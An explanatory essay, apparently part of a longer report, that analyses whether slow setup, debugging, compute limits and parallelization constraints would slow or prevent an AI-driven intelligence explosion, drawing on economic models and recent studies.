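Researchers can sometimes do more of the work that AI speeds up and less of the work that remains slow. For example, they can test all ten settings instead of thinking hard about which will work best. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily fast work can replace slow work. At σ = 0, every project needs the two in fixed proportions. Between 0 and 1, fast work can partly make up for a shortage of slow work. At 1 or above, enough fast work can make up for any shortage.

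If researchers divide their time between the two kinds of work in the best way, the speed-up becomes

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

This constant-elasticity formula becomes Amdahl's law at σ = 0. The table applies it to research in which AI speeds up 90 percent of the original work.

| σ | AI makes its share 20 times faster | AI does its share instantly | AI does its share instantly, but people keep to their old tasks |
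|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 9.3 | 27 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.61 | 12 | 370 | 37 |

The elasticity matters little when AI speeds up its share of the work 20 times, but enormously when AI is almost infinitely fast. Nobody knows the right value for AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a central value of 0.61 in a model of AI research and considers values from 0 to 0.83.

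The last column shows why it matters whether people can move to the slow work. A researcher who works alone automatically spends the time saved on whatever is left, but members of a team can switch only if they have the right skills. Suppose seven members of a team of ten do routine work and three make the difficult judgements. If AI takes over all the routine work and all seven can join the other three, the team makes the judgements 3.3 times as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts. If only two of the seven can, the speed-up is 1.7. Coordination also takes more time in a larger group, because ten people form 45 pairs and three people form only three.

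### Weak links

The same reasoning appeared earlier in economics. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses the term "weak links" for tasks whose scarcity limits total output. It summarises a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which machines gradually take over more of the economy's tasks. In that model, the tasks left to people may limit growth, but growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

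To find out how strong these limits have been, Jones and Tonetti estimated how much automation contributed to past growth in the United States. They had an OpenAI research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and judge which ones machines did in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti calculated that machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did. If firms had kept improving their machines but never used them for more tasks than in 1950, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

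They then simulated the future with a model in which machines also take over research tasks, assuming an elasticity of 0.3. If AI continues the pattern of the private economy as a whole, growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 5 percent of tasks always need people, perfect automation of the other 95 percent multiplies output by only about 3.6. Growth then eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

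These projections are preliminary and depend heavily on the tool's estimates. If private business actually automated at half the pace the tool estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The model also covers the whole economy, including kindergartens and electrical repairs, which don't slow AI research.

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky concedes that automating 99 percent of what scientific progress needs might have far less effect than automating all of it, and he calls this the weakest point in his case for a dramatic acceleration. But he argues that AI wouldn't have to automate the whole economy, because fully automating a few activities, such as designing computers and building robots and solar panels, could be enough. AI research involves even fewer activities. By Amdahl's law, it could run up to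 100 times as fast if people had to do only 1 percent of it.

Benjamin Jones, one of the three economists behind the 2019 model, applies the reasoning to research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his main example, σ is one half and a third of the research budget already goes to machines. If infinitely productive AI takes over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, research can become at most 4 times as fast. If it takes over 90 percent of them, the limit is 225 times. Amdahl's law would give limits of 2 and 15, because it doesn't let fast work substitute for slow work.

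On the same assumptions, AI can't make research ten times faster until it takes over about half of people's tasks, however good it is at them. If it took over 60 percent, machines would have to become 100 times more productive than they are now, and at 80 percent, ten times. Extending AI to more kinds of research work therefore speeds up research more than improving it at the work it already does. During ramp-up, a modest ability to find unfamiliar faults could help more than another large improvement in running standard tests.

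Benjamin Jones supports his choice of elasticity with an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which gave a value of about one half for the median field. That study varied the people on a team rather than the machines, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. In his own field, economics, a computer can take a minute to do a calculation for a large statistical regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, but the field's progress hasn't sped up by anything close to that much.

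### New tasks that favour people

So far we have treated the list of tasks as fixed, but research keeps producing new ones. In a model that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published in 2018, tasks are ordered from oldest to newest, and people's advantage over machines is greatest in the newest. Automation lets machines do newer and newer tasks, while inventors add new tasks and the oldest ones disappear.

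Suppose there are 100 tasks, of which machines do 60 and people do 40. Each year machines take over five of the people's tasks, and five new tasks for people replace the five oldest, which machines were doing. People still do 40. If this continues, people never run out of work, even though machines eventually take over every task that people do today. The model also tends to restore the balance when automation is rapid, because labour becomes cheaper relative to machines, which makes inventing new tasks for people more profitable.

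This describes ramp-up with dedicated automation well. By the time machines take over a process, people are starting the next one. Something similar may have happened in particle physics. Benjamin Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's observation that computers vastly improved some of the field's key tasks, but people still did a large share of the important research tasks.

The pattern breaks if machines can do new tasks as soon as they appear. If AI can do four of the five new tasks that appear each year, people lose five old tasks and gain one new one each year, and after ten years they have none left. Cheaper labour can't restore the balance if inventors can no longer find tasks at which people have an advantage. An AI agent is much more likely to break the pattern than a robot that must be programmed first.

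What counts as a new task is also debatable. Jones and Tonetti keep their list of tasks fixed and treat most inventions as new ways of doing old ones. Farmers have always tilled the soil, for example, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. By the same reasoning, finding out why a model got worse is an old task in AI research, even if the cause is different every time. If every new task were instead an additional one that a project had to complete, inventing tasks could slow research down, because each would be another possible weak link.

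### Steps that depend on their neighbours

Amdahl's law adds up the parts of a job regardless of their order. But a person who gives an agent several steps in a row may need to check only the last one. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, call such a run of steps a chain and give the following example, here with times in minutes.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one attempt by AI | Chance that AI succeeds |
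|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

A firm that considers each step separately would have people do the first two and AI the third, which takes 35.4 minutes on average. If AI does all three and a person checks only the final result, an attempt succeeds about 26 percent of the time, so the person needs about four checks on average, which take 15.6 minutes in total. The firm should therefore give AI the second step as well, even though people are much better at it.

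Some of the slow remainder could disappear in this way before AI becomes good at it, but only if the final check is quick and inexpensive and catches mistakes made in earlier steps. In a new process, the check often meets neither condition. The fault in SmolLM3's training program became apparent only after a trillion tokens. If each check took a week of training, four attempts would take a month.

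Difficult steps can also slow a job more than Amdahl's law suggests. Demirer and colleagues describe a job with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds of step alternate, the fastest option is to do all four by hand, which takes 28 minutes. If the two steps AI does fairly well are next to each other, it can do both with a single check, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. During ramp-up, something unexpected can interrupt almost any stage, so people may have to keep doing easy steps because they lie between hard ones.

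Ordinary jobs provide some evidence of this. When the steps that suit AI are more scattered, people use AI for a smaller share of the work, even if the number of suitable steps is the same. The comparison is observational and doesn't cover AI research specifically.

Chains can also make the benefits of better AI come in jumps. Demirer and colleagues give another example with two steps, in which AI's quality is rated from 0 to 1. The firm uses no AI below 0.5, uses it only for the easy step between 0.5 and about 0.92, and uses it for both steps above that. They also mention a related model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, in which automation comes in lumps because workers move their time to the tasks that remain. In either model, a long period in which better AI barely helps with new projects would be weak evidence that the next improvement won't help much either.

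### Avoiding the slow work, or automating it later

Researchers can also change their methods to avoid the slow work. Tesla did this when it removed the fibreglass mats that its robot couldn't pick up. A research team can start from a proven design, or choose ten experiments that an agent can set up in an hour over one that takes an engineer a month. This works only if the easier experiments answer the question. Hugging Face's automated methods for choosing training data did no better than careful tests by hand, so in that case extensive automated searching did not replace judgement. A team that always picks what agents can set up may also miss the ideas that would have helped most.

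AI can also take over more of the remaining work as it improves. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of METR's time horizon for a success rate of 50 percent automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. If people still do half of the original work, their share falls to 20 percent after one doubling, 8 percent after two and 3.2 percent after three. Amdahl's limit on the speed-up rises from 2 to 5, then 12.5 and 31. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and at that rate three doublings take about 13 months.

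The 60 percent figure comes from 96 test tasks that METR timed people doing. The range of values that Tadepalli considers plausible implies 30 to 73 percent per doubling. The calculation also assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI. Deciding whether to abandon a training method might take an experienced researcher only five minutes, yet AI may learn to do it well only after it can write programs that take people weeks.

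New tasks would slow the decline in people's share of the work. Suppose that during each doubling, new tasks replace a tenth of all research work, and only people can do them at first. People's share then stops falling at about 16 percent, and the limit on the speed-up stays near 6. If agents can do half of the new tasks from the start, people's share settles at about 8 percent and the limit at about 13.

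## Would setup and debugging stop an intelligence explosion?

AI can make research much faster without causing an intelligence explosion. Better software lets a company run more and better automated researchers on the same chips, but each improvement they find leaves fewer easy ones to find. Forethought's report, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, models which of these effects is stronger.

### The returns to research

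The report begins with a simplified example. An AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the two researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half, and four researchers then write 4.5 papers in just over a month. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so in theory infinitely many fit into eight months. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows.

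The general version uses a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. A new ability counts as a doubling if it raises AI researchers' output as much as doubling their number would. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Like Forethought's examples, the table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes a month.

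| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the fifth doubling | Time until software is 32 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 480 days | 930 days |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 98 days | 296 days |
| 1 | The same | 30 days | 150 days |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 14 days | 105 days |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 7.5 days | 84 days |

Progress that slows down can still be very fast at first. With r at 0.7, software becomes about 30 times better in ten months.

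Researchers estimate r by comparing how quickly software improved in the past with how quickly the number of people working on it grew. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Allowing for kinds of progress that such estimates miss, Forethought put r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4. It then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, which would not be true in an intelligence explosion on a fixed supply of chips. That range runs from the top row of the table to the bottom.

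*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports newer central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. At those values, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But the uncertainty ranges for the three fields stretch from 0.4 to 3.2, and the estimates measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field. Rapid growth in computing power during the period studied probably biases the estimates upward, while the omission of most improvements made after a model's initial training biases them downward.

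### Where slow setup would enter

Slow setup doesn't necessarily lower r. The historical estimates of r are based on the work of researchers who set up and debugged their own experiments, so AI that did this as well as they did would leave r unchanged. A lag matters if agents are worse at setup than at other research, or if setup takes a fixed amount of time no matter who does it.

Setup and debugging could delay an intelligence explosion. The loop in Forethought's model closes only when AI can do all of the research, so if agents need two more years to learn how to start difficult projects, an explosion begins two years later. It might then begin more abruptly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. A company whose capacity grew at that rate could run about 11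 times as many automated researchers after a two-year delay. But people would also have found more of the easy improvements by then. Forethought considers an explosion more likely if AI takes over research sooner, because r will have had less time to fall.

Setup could also put a minimum on the time each round of improvement takes, which Ord (2026) calls the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Most models leave it out by assuming that an improvement starts helping with the next one immediately. Ord proves that capability can approach infinity by some date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit in before that date. If every new generation of AI needs even one day of setup, capability can't approach infinity by any date, however much each generation improves on the last.

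Very rapid growth remains possible, though. The next table shows how much software would improve in a year with different minimum times.

| Minimum time per generation | Each generation is twice as good | Each generation is four times as good |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| 3 months | 16 times | 256 times |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 17 million times |

The first entry is close to the pace that Forethought estimated for software efficiency in early 2025. At that pace, if each generation only doubled efficiency, six months of unavoidable setup could cancel most of the benefit of automation, but one month would not. If each generation improved efficiency by a larger factor than the one before, growth would accelerate despite the setup time.

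Finally, slow setup could make extra researchers less useful, if many of them were waiting for the same new system to work. Suppose that doubling the number of automated researchers multiplies useful research effort by 2^s, where s is 1 if none of the extra effort is wasted. Progress then accelerates only if r × s is above 1. With r at 1.4 and s at 0.5, twice as many researchers get only 41 percent more done. Each doubling of the software then takes 16 percent longer than the last, rather than 18 percent less time as it would if s were 1, so progress gradually slows. A delay or a minimum generation time can't cause this by itself, so people who think ramp-up would prevent an explosion, rather than delay or slow it, need to show that s is low and will stay low.

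### Experiments still need chips

Agents that set up every experiment perfectly would still need chips to run them on. Hugging Face lost 11 percent of SmolLM3's computing time to a failed start and debugging. Perfect setup would have left the team about 12 percent more computing time for everything else, and a company can get that gain only once.

Whether researchers can make up for a fixed supply of chips by thinking harder depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years chips became much cheaper relative to researchers. The more easily a company can substitute one for the other, the more it should respond by buying extra computing power per researcher,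 and if it needs them in fixed proportions, the ratio should hardly change.

In Whitfill and Wu's basic analysis, when wages rose 1 percent relative to the price of computing, the companies bought about 2.6 percent more research computing per employee. With an elasticity of 2.6, enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips, and an explosion then depends on the same condition as in Forethought's model.

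But the models that companies were trying to improve also became much larger. If a researcher's computing budget and the size of a full training run both grow 100-fold, the researcher can run only as many full-size experiments as before. When Whitfill and Wu counted full-size experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments. An explosion could then happen only if ideas got so much easier to find as software improved that a fixed number of human researchers would eventually cause one too. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

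Both results come from the same 27 observations, which can't show which way of counting is right. The data for the second analysis are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the ratio of research computing to training computing, for OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This meant assuming that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, but the result depends on how companies adjust that number. Their staff figures also include people who don't do research, and some of their wage figures come from job advertisements.

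Researchers don't always need full-size experiments. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, a fixed ability to learn from small experiments multiplies the number of useful experiments only once. For further gains, that ability would have to keep improving. Automated researchers might improve it by designing better tests, studying each result more thoroughly and stopping experiments as soon as the answer is clear.

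Some improvements may also work only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found training methods became about 2.5 times as efficient each year in the largest models, but only 1.5 times in small ones. If software progress depends on scale, it would slow once the supply of chips stopped growing. However, researchers may have found so many methods that suit large models because they expected models to keep getting larger, and they might look for different methods if they no longer expected that.

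### A million researchers and one long experiment

Forethought assumes in its model that more automated researchers always speed up progress, however many there already are. Trammell (2026) disagrees in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Two research teams that do the same work produce hardly more knowledge than one, unlike two bakeries with the same recipe, which make twice as much bread as one. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different parts and combine the results.

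Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. With today's tools, no number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. Debugging has the same problem when one fault hides the next. Suppose a new training program has ten faults, each of which appears only after the previous one is fixed. Each fault has eight possible fixes, and each fix takes an hour to test. An engineer who always tries the right fix last needs 80 hours. Eight agents can test all eight fixes at once and finish in ten hours, but 8,000 agents would also need ten hours.

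Whether setup and debugging stop an intelligence explosion depends in the long run on how quickly people and AI get better at dividing up research. Trammell calls the tools for this, such as systems that coordinate teams of agents, "parallelization technology". If these tools improve as fast as the number of automated researchers grows, an explosion can happen as in the usual models. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, the explosion happens later. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

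A new copy of an agent starts with everything the original knew, whereas a new employee may need months to catch up. Trammell expects this to greatly increase the number of researchers who can usefully work together, though the increase would happen only once. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

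Nobody has measured how these limits change as agents improve. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit moves. Including problems where the code doesn't work at first would also be useful, because agents may be able to divide up optimisation much more easily than debugging.

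### Waiting for a new model to train

Training a leading model can take three months or more. If each improvement had to wait for a new model, each generation would take at least as long as a training run, even if setup were instant.

A company could use better software to shorten training runs. In Forethought's example, training becomes 30 times more efficient, and the company trains a system ten times larger in a third of the time. A two-month run would then take 20 days, and another such improvement would cut it to about a week. Companies can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, by giving it further training or better tools.

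Ord doubts that the fastest methods would go very far by themselves. An agent could take only seconds to redesign the program that manages its tools, but it would probably soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stayed the same. He thinks the generation time is unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that progress will speed up while machines take over the cycle, continue at a fast but steady rate once the cycle is as short as it can be, and then level off.

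This would not be an explosion in the strict mathematical sense, but Ord warns against finding that reassuring. If automation made AI progress ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade at the old rate.

### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a new version of a model might gain one point. They estimate that a one-point gain requires software about 15 percent more efficient. Historically, research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so a 15 percent efficiency gain takes about 15 percent more research effort. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore make research at least 15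 percent more productive.

Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI by spring 2026. Compounded evenly over the 16 points, that is about 9 percent a point, well below the threshold of 15 percent. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

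Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But the average gain per point could hide a recent increase. If AI hardly helped during the first ten points and the entire fourfold gain came from the last six, each of those six was worth about 26 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point is rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They mention a July 2026 OpenAI report that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

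The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he uses their model to conclude that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself". He emphasises diminishing returns: ideas get harder to find, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He still expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology.

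Cunningham and colleagues found a gap of less than twofold, but the difference depends mainly on one's estimate of how much AI has helped so far. If research productivity had risen only 1.4-fold over the 16 points, the low end of what METR's survey participants reported about the value of their work, the gain would be about 2 percent a point. The loop would then have to be seven times stronger, which is within Naam's range.

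Diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion. In Forethought's eight-month example, each doubling takes 50 percent more papers than the last, but progress still accelerates because the number of researchers grows even faster. Naam's argument therefore works only if returns diminish quickly enough to keep r below 1, and most historical estimates of r are above 1. He also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment of Anthropic, finished a month later, found that progress had roughly doubled. But staff and chips were growing too, so the doubling doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself.

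### Slow corporations

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, uses a thought experiment to argue for a large speed-up without estimating any of these parameters. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power.

| | Time to work | Research staff | Quality of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | Nobody better than today's median |
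| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | As at a leading AI company |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | Everybody world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers match the best people and work 50 times as fast. Most readers will probably expect SlowCorp to achieve very little in a week, even with a year's worth of computing. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of its year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and their best guess is about twentyfold. Anyone who thinks that slower researchers would severely hurt progress but faster ones would hardly help has to explain why the benefits of speed happen to run out at today's level.

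One possible explanation is that companies have already balanced their spending on people and chips. Similarly, a farm with a hundredth of its usual water loses most of its wheat, but one with 100 times as much gains little. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the computing power available to researchers has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so today's balance is unlikely to be special.

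Setup time is a stronger objection. SlowCorp's employees might spend most of their only week on setup. If it takes three working days, they have two left for research, while NormalCorp's employees have 247. NormalCorp therefore has about 124 times as much useful time as SlowCorp, rather than 50. AutomatedCorp has only about 51 times as much useful time as NormalCorp, because setup was already a tiny share of NormalCorp's year. SlowCorp may therefore do badly because of setup, which would be little evidence of how much faster researchers would gain.

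Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate for this problem. They also note that some projects are hard to start and finish even within a year, and would benefit from having 50 years. If research consists of many short projects that each need their own setup, setup takes the same share of everyone's time and the objection mostly no longer applies.

They allow for crowding by assuming that 50 times as many employees are worth only about three times as much. If Trammell is right about a limit to how many researchers can work together, 200,000 might be worth even less. The thought experiment also gives the size of a single jump in speed, but whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards depends on r.

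### Contact with the real world

Reed (2026) raises a different objection in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepting that AI may soon automate AI research but doubting that the resulting AI would be good at everything else. Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that it can't practise most things inside an AI company's data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. On this view, an isolated AI that improved itself against tests would get better at the tests, but not necessarily at the work they are supposed to represent.

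According to Reed, more efficient learning wouldn't solve the problem, because for most tasks there is nothing to learn from. The internet contains a lot of working code, but only descriptions of how people negotiate or run companies. He compares training on such descriptions to learning chess from commentary without ever seeing a game. Simulations wouldn't solve the problem either, because much of the missing information doesn't exist until somebody acts. For example, nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them.

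This is close to the argument from ramp-up, in which engineers have to run a new process to find out why it fails. If Reed is right, AI will face a ramp-up in every new field it enters, and better reasoning can't fully replace experience.

Reed accepts that coding is an exception, which matters because AI research is mostly done in code. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* makes the same distinction between AI research, where agents can quickly test whether a change speeds up their own work, and fields such as biology, where progress may depend on slow and expensive experiments. An explosion could therefore begin in AI research even if other fields took much longer to benefit from it.

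Cunningham and colleagues also think a narrow acceleration of this kind is more likely than a broad one, at least in the near term. But they suggest that an AI built to do well on tests might discover methods that let models learn from very few examples after their release, which would turn narrow progress into broad progress. Reed anticipates this reply and argues that the AI would need to try learning methods on a wide variety of real problems to choose between them.

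That seems too strong. A company could compare learning methods on unfamiliar games, programming languages and branches of mathematics, all of which it can create or check on its own computers. The better method might work less well in a hospital or a factory, but some of its advantage would probably carry over, since people also learn much of how to learn at school. AI companies aren't isolated either, since an agent used by thousands of businesses can go through thousands of ramp-ups at once, and the lessons from each can improve the next version. Reed himself expects superintelligence to come, but through wide use rather than from a sealed data centre.

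### What researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 people, most of them researchers at leading AI companies or universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. One professor predicted that when AI can carry out complete research cycles, "the human will become the bottleneck", and that companies will do all they can to remove people from the process.

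The interviewees disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. Company researchers see the newest systems earlier and know more about how the companies use them, but people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to work at these companies. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through other participants, so the sample probably overrepresents people who take the idea seriously.

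In a study METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029, and the median experienced forecaster gave 8 percent. These forecasts are old for this field, and METR's later finding at Anthropic suggests that a large acceleration came sooner than most of the forecasters expected.

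More data may not settle the disagreement. Toner and colleagues warned in their workshop report that people with different assumptions about automated research can interpret the same new evidence differently. If agents take over half of the setup and debugging that people still do, those who expect an explosion will see the last obstacles disappearing, while those who expect new kinds of human work to keep appearing will see a repeat of what happened after every earlier advance.

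Ord gives a mathematical reason for the same difficulty. Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how the loop behaves over its whole course, and slow growth can give way to much faster growth later. Measurements over a limited period therefore can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what comes afterward. He recommends that AI companies report their generation times, particularly for training new models. Generation times that kept falling as agents took over more of the setup would be evidence against a fixed minimum, at least until they leveled off.
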